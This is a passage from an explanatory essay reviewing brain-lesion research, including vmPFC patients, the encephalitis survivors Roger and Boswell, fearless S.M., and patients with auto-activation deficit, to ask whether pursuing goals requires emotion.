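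The patients kept choosing to squeeze the handle when they could have rested, and did so more often when the reward was larger. Someone who had lost all goals would have no reason to do this. Their pursuit of money therefore depended on both the effort required and the money offered. However, the three groups happened to have similar levels of apathy, a general loss of motivation, so the experiment shows that people with vmPFC damage can remain willing to work for their own reward, but not that they usually do. The patients also didn't have to begin the task on their own, because the experimenter explained it and started every trial.

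The mapping of the damage was less clear than the comparison between groups. Patients with damage near the midline tended to work less for the stranger and more for themselves. Those with damage further to the side were more willing to help than other vmPFC patients, but this may only mean that they behaved more normally, not that their injury made them unusually generous.

### Learning on somebody else's behalf

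Lost emotion may explain the lack of effort for strangers, but nobody has shown that the patients who felt least for others worked least for them. People with vmPFC damage often show less compassion and guilt, and both can motivate people to help. But in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), 28 people with vmPFC damage did not rate themselves as reliably less empathetic than other people rated themselves. They may have overestimated their empathy, since MJ, the patient with damage confined to the vmPFC on both sides, seems to lack it in everyday life.

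Gueguen and colleagues gave their patients a learning task. Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which gave 100 points on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. The points became money for the participant in some rounds and money for another person in others, and in the remaining rounds they were worth nothing. The comparison groups were 21 people with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people.

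A standard model of this kind of learning has people adjust their estimate of a symbol after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

If someone expects 50 points and has a learning rate of 0.2, getting 100 points raises their estimate to 60, and getting nothing lowers it to 40. The difference between the points they get and the points they expected is called the prediction error. The version of the model that best explained people's choices had one learning rate for results that were better than expected and another for those that were worse.

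Compared with the other groups, the vmPFC patients learned less accurately when playing for the other person than when playing for nobody. They responded less to good results for the other person and more to bad ones, which could lead them to abandon a good symbol after a run of bad luck.

More surprisingly, the usual advantage of playing for oneself was smaller in these patients. They were as accurate when the points were worthless as when the points were worth money to them. Reber's patients learned normally which key to press, so people with vmPFC damage can learn which actions are rewarded, but their own gain seems to improve that learning less than usual.

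### Reward and the speed of movement

People also move faster when they expect a bigger reward, usually without meaning to. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, Manohar and Husain (2016) used this effect to measure how strongly reward energises action. They compared 32 healthy people with 19 patients who had damage to the middle of the frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage.

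On each trial, participants looked at one of three discs while a recorded voice told them the most they could win (0p, 10p or 50p). The other two discs then lit up 80 milliseconds apart. Participants had to ignore the first and look at the second as quickly as possible, and they won less the longer they took. An infrared camera tracked their eyes.

| Average peak speed of the eye movement | Nothing to win | Up to 50p to win |
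|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 458 degrees per second | 489 degrees per second |
| Patients | 443 degrees per second | 459 degrees per second |

The prospect of 50p sped up the patients' eye movements about half as much as healthy people's, though the groups did not differ reliably in overall speed. Reward also widened the patients' pupils less, a sign that it produced less bodily arousal. But reward reduced how often people looked at the wrong disc by a similar amount in both groups, so the patients still cared about the money.

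Lockwood and colleagues found no average difference in how strongly reward size affected vmPFC patients' willingness to work. The two results are compatible, because a person can decide that £10 is worth the walk and still walk no faster than they would for £5. Deciding to act and putting energy into the action may depend on somewhat different systems.

Patients also varied widely around these averages. Some sped up for money more than healthy people did, and one was far outside the healthy range. The patients who sped up most tended to have damage in particular parts of the vmPFC, especially near the midline. This would be strange if the vmPFC produced the drive. Manohar and Husain suggest that the basal ganglia respond to expected reward, and that the vmPFC regulates how much this response affects behaviour. Damage to the vmPFC could then weaken or strengthen the effect, depending on its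 location.

The vmPFC and the basal ganglia influence each other. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage is associated with decreased ventral striatum volume and response to reward* (2016) reports that patients had less activity than healthy people in the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, while they waited for a reward, and that one section of it was smaller. Damage to the vmPFC may therefore reduce drive partly through its effects on the ventral striatum. Damage to the basal ganglia themselves can remove the effect of incentives more completely.

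Thirteen of Manohar and Husain's 19 patients were clinically apathetic, five of them severely. Yet how apathetic patients were did not reliably predict how much reward sped up their eye movements. Apathy in daily life probably involves more than a weak response to an offered reward. It may have more to do with situations in which nobody offers one.

### Staying with a half-full net

People need to stay with a goal long enough to reach it without wasting time on hopeless ones. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) used a computer game about fishing to study this balance.

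Players earn money only by filling a net with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn, three bars show how much of each is on offer, and the player adds one of these amounts to the net. The net can hold only one kind of seafood, so a player who switches loses everything collected. The amounts on offer drift from turn to turn and occasionally jump or collapse.

A player's net holds 40 units and already contains 20 units of crab. Crab is now arriving at two units a turn, so the net needs ten more turns to fill. Octopus has jumped to ten units a turn, which would fill an empty net in four turns. If the offers stay roughly the same, the player should throw away the crab and save six turns. Many people find this hard because it means giving up half a net, a tendency economists call the sunk-cost fallacy.

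To judge when switching was worthwhile, Holton and colleagues wrote a program that simulated many possible future offers and estimated how long each kind of seafood would take to fill the net. They then estimated how likely each player was to switch:

*P*(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*V*))

Here *V* is the advantage of switching according to the program, *β*₀ is the player's general readiness to switch and *β*₁ is how strongly the player responds to that advantage. The player is equally likely to stay or switch when *V* = −*β*₀/*β*₁. Holton and colleagues call this value the persistence bias. It is zero for a player with no bias and positive for a player who waits until switching is clearly better.

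The first players were 30 healthy people, who typically kept collecting the same seafood for too long, especially when the net was nearly full. As the net filled up, they responded less to good alternatives and to bad news about the current seafood, but their response to alternatives weakened faster. In a separate task, they remembered the position of the seafood they were collecting better than the positions of the others. This difference tended to be largest in the players with the strongest bias towards persisting. A goal thus seems to narrow people's attention, which makes them slow to notice something better. In brain scans, activity in the vmPFC tracked players' progress even between decisions, most strongly in those who persisted most.

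The researchers then recruited 26 people with brain damage and analysed the results of 23, excluding one who failed the comprehension questions and two who could not complete the task. The patients played 250 turns online while on the telephone with a researcher. Across the whole brain, only damage to an area of the vmPFC reliably predicted a lower persistence bias. Five patients had damage there, and four of them also had damage at the exact spot identified in the scans of healthy people.

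On average, these five patients needed 0.76 fewer turns to fill a net than the patients with damage elsewhere. They also needed 0.32 fewer than healthy people of their age, though this difference could be chance. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, and the simulation program described their play better than simpler strategies did. They did better because they made the usual mistake in this game, persisting for too long, less often.

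Five patients are too few to settle the question, and the damaged area was only slightly larger than the minimum the statistics required. But the patients' results agree with the scans, which makes the finding more credible. If the finding is right, the vmPFC helps people stick to a goal but is not necessary for having one, since these patients still chose a kind of seafood, collected it over several turns and gave it up when that was sensible.

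Being less committed might do much more harm outside the game. As Holton and colleagues note, ignoring alternatives usually saves effort and keeps behaviour organised. EVR would abandon a client's papers for something more interesting, as we might expect if his goals no longer protected him from temptation. But he also held on to a failing business, so weak commitment can't explain everything he did.

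### MJ, who bet well but could not order dinner

vmPFC damage also weakened some common biases in a betting game described in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*. The players were MJ, 16 patients with damage to the middle of the frontal lobe on one side, and 33 healthy people. On each turn they picked one of two coloured squares and bet money that it would win. Each colour had either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, and these chances changed independently about every 12 turns.

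A £1 bet on a 70% colour gains 40p on average, and the same bet on a 30% colour loses 40p. When both colours are at 30%, even the best choice is worth only a small bet. A good player bases the size of the bet only on the chance that the chosen colour will win. Healthy people raised their bets when their colour was doing well, but they also stayed close to their previous bet and bet less when the other colour was good too.

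MJ won £114, more than anyone else. The healthy players won about £14 on average and the 16 other patients about £8. MJ did not win significantly more often than healthy players. He earned more because he placed his large bets at the right times and was less influenced by his previous bet. The patients with damage on one side were also less influenced by their previous bet, and the value of the other colour hardly affected them. The damage reduced these biases without increasing their winnings, perhaps because they bet more overall.

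MJ may have been good at this kind of game before his injury, since he had done well at school and held a demanding job. Chance may also have helped him get the highest score in a group of 50 players. Still, his results make it hard to argue that vmPFC damage on both sides always ruins decisions about money. They also complicate the evidence on reversal learning, because he kept up with the changing colours as well as healthy people did.

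MJ struggles with ordinary decisions, especially when there are many options, and may take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. This slowness makes him the closest match to EVR among the patients in these experiments. MJ's damage is confined to the vmPFC, so EVR's slowness need not have come from his larger lesion. The difference between MJ's betting and his ordering suggests that the number of options matters, since the betting game offered only two colours.

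His doctors describe his mood and motivation as normal. He returned to work after the injury and kept his job without difficulty. His case shows that someone can have great difficulty choosing from a menu without any general lack of goals. It doesn't test whether people can pursue goals without emotion, because he has emotions, including outbursts of temper that can last an hour.

### Stubborn in one task and flexible in another

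The patients in these experiments kept some of the abilities involved in pursuing a goal and lost others:

| Ability | After vmPFC damage |
|---|---|
| Learning which action brings a reward | Mostly kept, with less benefit from playing for oneself |
| Liking a food less after eating a lot of it | Kept, according to patients' ratings |
| Working for one's own reward | Kept |
| Working for someone else's reward | Reduced |
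| Moving faster for a bigger reward | Reduced on average, but stronger in some patients |
| No longer choosing a food after going off it | Impaired |
| Staying with a goal when something better appears | Reduced, which helped in the fishing game |

The last two rows seem to conflict. Reber's patients kept collecting a food they no longer wanted, while Holton's were unusually willing to give up what they were collecting. But the two tasks required people to get the relevant information from different places. Holton's fishing game showed every offer on the screen. In Reber's food experiment, the screen and the keys had stayed the same, and only the person's feelings about one of the foods had changed.

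*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* suggests that the vmPFC normally lets context influence decisions. Context could include how full someone is, the crab already in the net and the size of the last bet. Fullness is a good reason to change what you collect, so people who ignore it do worse. The other two are poor guides to what to do next, so people who give them less weight do better. On this account, losing the influence of context makes patients stubborn in one experiment and flexible in another.

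The idea fits these three experiments well, but it was proposed after most of the results, and almost anything can count as context. It also does not obviously explain why patients work less for strangers. The studies are not fully independent either. The neurologist Sanjay Manohar co-wrote all the patient studies described here on effort, eye movements, fishing, betting and learning for others, and the team recruited many of the patients in Oxford, so some people may have taken part in several experiments. A stronger test would give the same patients two versions of the fishing game, where the amount already in the net should affect their choice in only one.

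## Roger, who kept his appetite and interests after losing most of his limbic system

People with vmPFC damage usually keep the amygdala, the insula and several other regions that researchers associate with emotion, so their goals might depend on what those regions still do. A patient called Roger lost nearly all of these regions. In 1980, when he was 28 and an assistant manager at a department store, he developed a high fever and an intense headache. A doctor diagnosed flu and sent him home, where his colleagues later found him unconscious. He had herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection that kills more than 70% of people who go without antiviral treatment, and he spent nine days in a coma.

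The virus tends to attack the limbic system, a loose name for a set of connected regions around the inner edge of the brain. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, measured how much of Roger's insula and anterior cingulate cortex remained. The other entries in this table come from detailed readings of his scans:

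| Region | Damage |
|---|---|
| Amygdala | Destroyed on both sides |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | About 99% lost |
| Insula | About 90% lost |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, which overlaps with the vmPFC | All of the right side affected, and the back and inner parts of the left |
| Hippocampus | Destroyed on the right, about 80% lost on the left |
| Hypothalamus | Mostly spared |
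| Limbic striatum, the part of the basal ganglia most involved in reward | Largely spared, though smaller than normal |

Roger kept his intelligence. He had an IQ of 106 in 1999 and completed all six rounds of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, as EVR did. But his general memory score was 57, where the average is 100, and he remembers almost nothing that has happened since his illness. When researchers show him pictures of the planes hitting the World Trade Center, he often guesses that Russia is attacking America.

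### What he went on doing

Roger lived with his parents until 2003 and then moved to a care home for people with brain injuries. In his free time he played solitaire and listened to his large collection of 1960s rock records. When he heard a song from those years, he could name the artist and the B-side. He was an excellent bowler and competed in a weekly league. He had had type 1 diabetes since his early teens, and he tested his own blood sugar and injected himself with insulin three times a day.

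Some of this could be old habit. By the time he fell ill, he had been managing his diabetes for more than a decade, and the records came from his youth. His jokes are harder to explain as habit. His family remembers him as reserved before the illness, but afterwards he would walk up to strangers unprompted and tell them jokes, many from a handwritten notebook in his pocket. Philippi and colleagues report that he sometimes told dirty jokes to men but never to women. He seems to have chosen a joke because he expected a particular listener to enjoy it, which comes close to the definition of goal-directed action.

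After his illness, Roger also began to collect and keep matchbooks, pens, napkins, cotton balls and shiny bits of metal, much as EVR kept his broken fans. The Iowa researchers who studied him call this collecting compulsive and could find no purpose in it. It is therefore weak evidence that he had goals in the strict sense, though he plainly wanted the objects.

Roger's memory is so poor that his persistence is hard to assess. He can't easily pursue a new project that he would have to remember the next day, so his lack of long-term plans is weak evidence of how losing emotional regions affects goals. Managing his diabetes is an exception, because he learned about the disease before the infection. During two weeks of testing at Iowa, 68 readings of his blood sugar averaged near the high end of the recommended range. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral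 damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports an interview in which he gave pricking his finger for a blood test as an example of something that hurts but doesn't bother him much. He said, "It's painful, but I have to do it." He therefore understood that the test was worth a little pain, even if long practice or a reminder from staff got him started.

### Eating without taste or fullness

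Roger had an enormous appetite. Unless somebody supervised him, he would eat until he was sick, with no sign of feeling full. Yet he carefully avoided sweets and sugary soft drinks.

Roger's memory problems make it harder to conclude that his appetite survived the loss of emotion. The amnesic patient H.M., whose surgeons removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes to treat epilepsy, rarely mentioned being hungry, thirsty or in pain, according to Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985). Roger has extensive damage in the same area. He may have trouble noticing when he is full or remembering that he has eaten, and either could make him overeat without any change in how much he wants food.

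The infection also destroyed his senses of taste and smell. He can't tell sugar, salt and plain water apart, so he can't be eating for the flavour. However, he doesn't know that he has lost these senses. When Philippi and colleagues blindfolded him and held a lemon under his nose, he smelled nothing. Once he could see the lemon, he insisted that he could smell it and explained, "I guess sight makes things easier." The researchers suggest that seeing the lemon brought back memories of how lemons smell. Seeing a meal might similarly remind him of how much he used to enjoy eating.

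Because Roger can't taste sugar, he must avoid it by recognising which foods contain it. His appetite therefore doesn't lead him to eat everything edible. He follows a rule that protects his health, though he has kept to a strict diet since his teens and may no longer need to think about the reason for it.

Roger is also an exception to the link that Lyu and colleagues found between insula damage and loss of appetite. One exception can't overturn a pattern across hundreds of people, but it shows that someone can be very hungry with hardly any insula. His hypothalamus, which tracks the body's need for energy, looked mostly healthy on the scans. Hunger may therefore have affected his behaviour without the regions he lost, whether or not hunger counts as an emotion.

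### A cheerful man who sometimes lost his temper

Roger still showed emotion, so his case is not a strong counterexample to the claim that goals need emotion. He laughed a lot and readily showed amusement, interest and excitement. His parents and sister all said he was "always happy", and happier than before the illness. On a mood questionnaire, he scored normally for positive emotion and as low as possible for negative emotion. What other people saw is better evidence than his answers, because some questionnaires asked how he had felt over the past few weeks, which he could not remember.

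Roger was seldom sad or worried. Like other patients without an amygdala, he did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. But he had short bursts of anger when he felt somebody was limiting his independence. He once got angry when a caregiver refused him an apple because his blood sugar was too high. This is good evidence that he wanted the apple, but not that he could have wanted it without emotion, since the desire and the anger appeared together. The anger may have been a result of the blocked goal rather than the source of the goal, as Minsky's argument would predict.

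Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested Roger's response to pain, which many researchers had thought depends on the insula and anterior cingulate. On each of four days, he put a hand into water at 0 °C and, for comparison, into warm water. A curtain hid the water, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He rated either the intensity or the unpleasantness of the pain, and the researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because he had amnesia.

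His rating reached 10 out of 10 in three of the four cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth, but stayed close to zero in warm water. The researchers had asked him to keep his hand in for as long as he could, and he pulled it out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. This comparison is rough, because the healthy men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55. He shouted much more than healthy people usually do, and once said, "I want it out!" His facial expressions, heart rate and sweating also changed in the cold water, so it is very unlikely that he was only saying what people are supposed to say.

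Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help restrain the response to pain. They also think Roger's brain may have reorganised itself after the infection to preserve such a vital function. The Iowa group first saw him in 1994, 14 years after he fell ill, so his case can't show how much emotion or motivation someone has in the first months after such an injury.

### Knowing what he needs

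Philippi and colleagues tested whether Roger felt in control of his own actions, since a person might eat, play cards and tell jokes without that feeling. They gave him ten seconds to drag a blue box onto a green one with a computer mouse. On some trials, the computer secretly moved the blue box for part of the time. Roger then rated how much control he had. His ratings fell as his real control fell, just as healthy people's did. He also found tickling himself less ticklish than being tickled by a researcher, as is normal.

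In a long interview, Roger said he knew "who I am, what I need, how to survive". When the interviewer asked whether he was scared to die, he said, "I'd delay it as long as I can." He said he would love to be immortal, if someone could prove that he was.

These answers sound like those of a man with at least one very long-term goal, but they may be out of date. Roger rated himself as introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as outgoing, which matches how he behaved around the researchers. Philippi and colleagues think his amnesia has kept him from updating his picture of himself. If so, he might also be reporting wishes from before 1980. He keeps injecting his insulin, which is better evidence that he still wants to stay alive.

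### Boswell, whose memory lasts only seconds

In 30 years of research on brain damage, the Iowa group came across only one other encephalitis survivor who had lost about as much of the limbic system, a man they call Boswell, or Patient B. Roger has more damage than Boswell to the anterior cingulate and right frontal lobe, but less to the left temporal lobe. Boswell's memory is even worse than Roger's, and he can hold on to new information for only a few seconds.

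Boswell matters mainly because his insula was destroyed on both sides, whereas Roger has a small island of insula left on one side. Scans suggest that this island no longer communicates with the rest of Roger's brain, but a critic could say that it keeps his feelings going. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, found that all aspects of feeling were intact in Boswell. They propose that basic feelings arise first below the cortex, where the brainstem receives signals from the body, and that the cortex mostly connects those feelings with imagination and decision-making. On this view, a patient with a badly damaged cortex could be moved by pain or pleasure but use those feelings poorly when making decisions.

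Tranel and Damasio showed in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* that Boswell could also still learn to associate new people with the pleasant or unpleasant manner they displayed, although he did not know that he had learned anything. This kind of learning must therefore be possible without the amygdala or the hippocampus. It could give someone a reason they cannot explain to approach one person and avoid another.

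Boswell's food preferences seem to have suffered more. Caltech's *preferring taste and recognizing it may involve separate brain areas study shows* describes an Iowa patient, almost certainly Boswell, who could not name familiar foods by taste or smell and showed remarkably little preference among foods and drinks. Roger, by contrast, strictly avoided sugar, but he had a medical reason to. The Iowa patient's indifference need not come from a loss of emotion, because a man who can't identify food by its flavour may also have less reason to prefer one dish to another.

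### S.M., who lost most of her fear

A smaller lesion can remove one emotion and leave most of the others. The patient S.M. has damage to the amygdala on both sides but little elsewhere. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes her visit to an exotic pet shop. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but she held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger, more dangerous snake, and staff had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and she attributed her behaviour to "curiosity".

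At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the corridors and poked one of the actors in the head to find out what it felt like. She rated her fear at zero and said she was excited. Frightening films did not scare her either, but she liked one enough to ask for its title so she could rent it later that day. She could evidently form a goal and put off acting on it.

For three months S.M. also carried a small computer that asked her at random times to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. Across 156 entries, only six consistently got the lowest rating: afraid, fearful, scared, nervous, guilty and ashamed. She reported sadness, anger, happiness and other emotions at various strengths. The researchers concluded that her loss is specific to fear, but it may be a little broader, since guilt and shame are not forms of fear. They are clearly right, though, that calling her emotionless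 "is simply false".

S.M.'s case gives some support to the idea that at least one kind of goal needs emotion. She said she wanted to avoid snakes, but without fear she did not avoid them. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she has often returned to the kinds of situation that had put her in danger. Knowing that something is dangerous seems a poor substitute for fearing it. Some vmPFC patients had the same trouble with the bad decks in the gambling task. But S.M. lost only the aims that fear would normally support, and she kept both her other aims and the emotions that might support them.

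Even her fear was not entirely gone. The 2011 study had exposed her only to threats from outside, and Feinstein and colleagues wrote that a threat from inside the body might work through the brainstem instead. To test this, researchers gave her air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating when it builds up in the blood. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that two other patients with the same rare genetic disease and 12 healthy people also breathed the gas through a mask. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports that all three patients felt fear and had panic attacks.

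A woman who for two decades had seemed unable to feel fear panicked when exposed to the right trigger. The amygdala seems to be necessary for recognising many outside threats and responding to them with fear, but fear can arise without it. Failing to provoke an emotion in a patient, even with snakes and a haunted house, is weak evidence that the patient can't feel it.

### Losing emotional regions without losing emotion

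Roger's case is less decisive than the name "limbic system" suggests. Paul MacLean introduced the term in 1952 for a group of regions that he thought turned experience into feelings. Within a few years, H.M.'s operation had shown that removing some of those regions from both sides of the brain mainly impairs memory. Damage to several others has the same effect, and neuroscientists still don't agree on how to decide which regions belong to the system. A person can therefore lose most of it and, like Roger, have severe amnesia but keep much of their emotion.

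To refute the claim that goal-directed behaviour requires emotion, researchers would need a patient who was awake, able to act and wanted things, but had no evaluative responses at all. If Damasio and colleagues are right about where feelings begin, such a patient would need damage to the brainstem, which also controls breathing and wakefulness, so few people could survive the damage and still pursue goals.

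Roger's injury also spared some of the regions that may matter most for starting to act. Philippi and colleagues note that damage to the anterior cingulate can leave people almost motionless and silent when it extends to the supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region that helps prepare movements. Roger's supplementary motor area is intact on the left. Most of the circuit through his limbic striatum and the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the limbic striatum, is also intact. Damage to that circuit can leave people doing almost nothing until someone prompts them.

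## Patients who stop acting unless someone prompts them

The defender in the LessWrong thread compared a person without emotion to a computer in standby mode. Two French neurologists, Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois, described patients with auto-activation deficit in almost the same way. *Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) quotes their conclusion that these patients' minds are "on stand-by" when the patients are alone, but that they recover nearly all their abilities when other people stimulate them.

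Laplane and colleagues described three such patients in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984). The damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, through which most signals leave the basal ganglia. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no trouble with movement, but they did hardly anything on their own initiative. When someone prompted them, they became active for a while.

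Michel Habib's *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose globus pallidus was damaged on both sides by carbon monoxide. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest before going home. After sunset she still had not moved. Another time she lay down under a beach umbrella, stayed there as the shade moved away, and got badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes what seems to be the same episode and adds that she felt the heat. Feeling the heat was evidently not enough to make her move, whereas Roger shouted and pulled his hand out of the ice water.

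Baars repeats two more of Laplane and Dubois's examples. One man lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and, when asked what he was doing, said he was waiting for a light. Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. Both men seem to have had an aim, though somebody may have sent the second one out to mow, but they failed to start the next step. The Corsican woman and similar patients also had trouble persisting. They performed a task correctly once they had started but tended to stop unless somebody kept them going.

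A businessman developed the condition after a wasp sting. He did almost nothing all day, though later he could buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television. When someone got him started, he could play bridge at a high level. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) describes a man, probably the same one, who had strong compulsions without the usual anxiety or doubt. One of Laplane's early patients felt he had to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Patients can therefore start some activities without prompting, but counting to a multiple of nine is poor evidence of a goal.

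### Hunger and duty

Habib uses an older name for the condition, athymhormia, which two psychiatrists coined in 1922 from Greek words for feeling and impulse. He and a colleague revived the name to describe two men who had small strokes on both sides of the brain in the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia.

One was a 64-year-old retired police officer who made no plans and showed no sign of wanting anything. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. When he ate, he seemed equally satisfied with dishes he used to like and dishes he used to dislike. No other patient in this literature comes closer to having no goals. But Habib also reports that the officer had lost his appetite, so we can't tell whether he was hungry and did nothing about it or was never hungry.

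The other was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and fine food. After the strokes he had to force himself to get up. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. He had no appetite and ate only "by principle". He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. Habib followed him for more than seven years and saw no improvement.

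The professor's case is hard to explain if goals need emotion. He ate without appetite or enjoyment, presumably because he knew that people have to eat. The teaching may have been habit, as he himself suggested, but a man acting purely from habit should not have to force himself out of bed. A sense of duty may itself be emotional, since people who neglect their duties feel guilty or worried, but Habib never saw him anxious, and the professor complained of nothing in all that time. The case rests on one man's description of his own motives, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a belief about what one ought to do can produce some action without enjoyment or appetite.

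His intellect was not entirely normal. He failed to find even the first rule of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in 50 attempts, whereas EVR and Roger completed all six rounds. The examiner doesn't reveal the rules, so people have to search for them unprompted, and he may have lost the ability to do that.

### An empty mind without sadness

The professor could sit silently in front of his neurologist for a very long time, waiting for the first question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking about nothing. The police officer also reported having no thoughts.

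Such reports are hard to interpret, because someone may have thoughts and fail to notice or remember them. *Where is my mind* (Andrillon and Demertzi, 2025) notes that even researchers who study healthy people have defined "mind blanking" in very different ways. The emptiness is also not constant. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), some who had blank minds by day reported dreams. These patients could still produce thoughts and images, but apparently not while awake with nothing to respond to.

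A person who sits in a chair all day and has lost interest in everything may look depressed. Habib distinguishes his patients from depressed people, who are sad and tend to dwell on negative thoughts, because his patients reported no sadness and no thoughts. An examiner therefore has to ask what patients think and feel, since inactivity alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

In at least some cases, questionnaires support distinguishing this inactivity from depression. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome*, describe a 78-year-old woman who, after a stroke, did nothing without strong stimulation, but whose answers on a depression scale did not indicate depression. She could still describe a busy morning of purposeful activity, though she did not get up to carry it out. In a nursing home, she said that she got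 up at six to make breakfast for her children, who had left home decades earlier.

### Akinetic mutism

People with akinetic mutism do even less. They are awake and may follow others with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak. Lyndon (2025) says the causes include damage to the inner side of the frontal lobes, the basal ganglia and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain). The patients are not paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that they may swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone.

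Neurologists have often treated aboulia and auto-activation deficit as much the same thing, a mild form of akinetic mutism. On this view, the conditions reflect different amounts of damage to a general activating system in the brain. Habib thinks auto-activation deficit is a more specific failure to turn emotion into action. In practice, the clearest difference is that a good prompt can get someone with auto-activation deficit to do something complex, such as play bridge, while someone with akinetic mutism may manage only a word or a simple movement.

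In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a woman he calls Mrs T, who lay silent after a stroke damaged the inner parts of both frontal lobes. After recovering, she told him that she had simply had nothing to say, and that nothing had stopped her from speaking. According to a summary published by the Swiss university EPFL, however, many patients feel a "counter-will" opposing any movement they attempt. A patient who feels such resistance still has an aim, which Mrs T apparently lacked. Her account is better evidence because it comes from an identifiable patient, but the condition varies enough that both descriptions could be accurate.

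The patient in *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* made no effort to move, eat or use the toilet. Yet his old personality returned several times, often after an epileptic seizure. Once, he wanted to know about the sale of his beloved fishing boat, but by the next morning he was silent and motionless again. His attachment to the boat had clearly survived in a form his brain could recover. It doesn't follow that he cared about the boat while he was mute, since people also keep their attachments during dreamless sleep without feeling them.

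### A circuit from emotion to action

Habib attributes auto-activation deficit to damage in a circuit that runs from the anterior cingulate cortex to the lower part of the striatum, then to the lower part of the globus pallidus, then to the thalamus, and back to the cingulate. The amygdala also sends signals into the striatum. Habib proposes that this circuit converts the emotional value of things into action, and that it drives two neighbouring circuits, one for movement and one for thought. When this circuit fails, the other two still work but are idle, so an outside prompt can start them.

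The best evidence for the circuit is that damage at different points in it causes similar inertia. A 58-year-old travelling salesman had a small stroke in each side of the thalamus. He became indifferent to visitors and gifts, and once dressed in the morning he went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day. His memory and reasoning recovered within a year, but his initiative did not. Another patient had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus and, several years later, another in the left frontal white matter. He lost his drive only after the second stroke, as we would expect if one intact side is enough to maintain it.

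However, damage to these regions often has no such effect. Bhatia and Marsden (1994) reviewed published cases in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* and found aboulia in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus. *Mutisme akinétique et lésion bipallidale après intoxication médicamenteuse à l'hydroxyzine* (2016) questions whether pallidal damage causes akinetic mutism, because patients with the damage vary so much, as do the scans of patients who are mute. Roger also kept his initiative despite losing most of his anterior cingulate, though his striatum was largely spared.

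### Squeezing on instruction and squeezing for money

If Habib is right, a patient should still respond emotionally to a reward but fail to act on that response. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested this in 13 people with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides. It compared them with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's disease deprives the striatum of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward, and often causes apathy.

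Everyone squeezed a handle under two conditions. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win various amounts of money, and their winnings depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured how much people sweated in response to the money.

| | Auto-activation deficit, compared with Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|
| Adjusting force to instructions | No difference |
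| Sweating in response to the money | No difference |
| Adjusting force to the amount of money | Patients failed to do this, unlike those with Parkinson's disease |

The patients could control their grip well when told what to do. Their bodies also responded to the amount of money at stake, but the patients squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

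Healthy people normally squeeze harder when more money is at stake, whether they stand to win or lose it, as 29 participants did in *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and Draganski, 2007), the source of this task, people squeezed harder for a pound than for a penny even when the coin's picture flashed by too quickly for them to identify it. The link between money and effort that the patients lost therefore doesn't seem to depend on conscious feeling.

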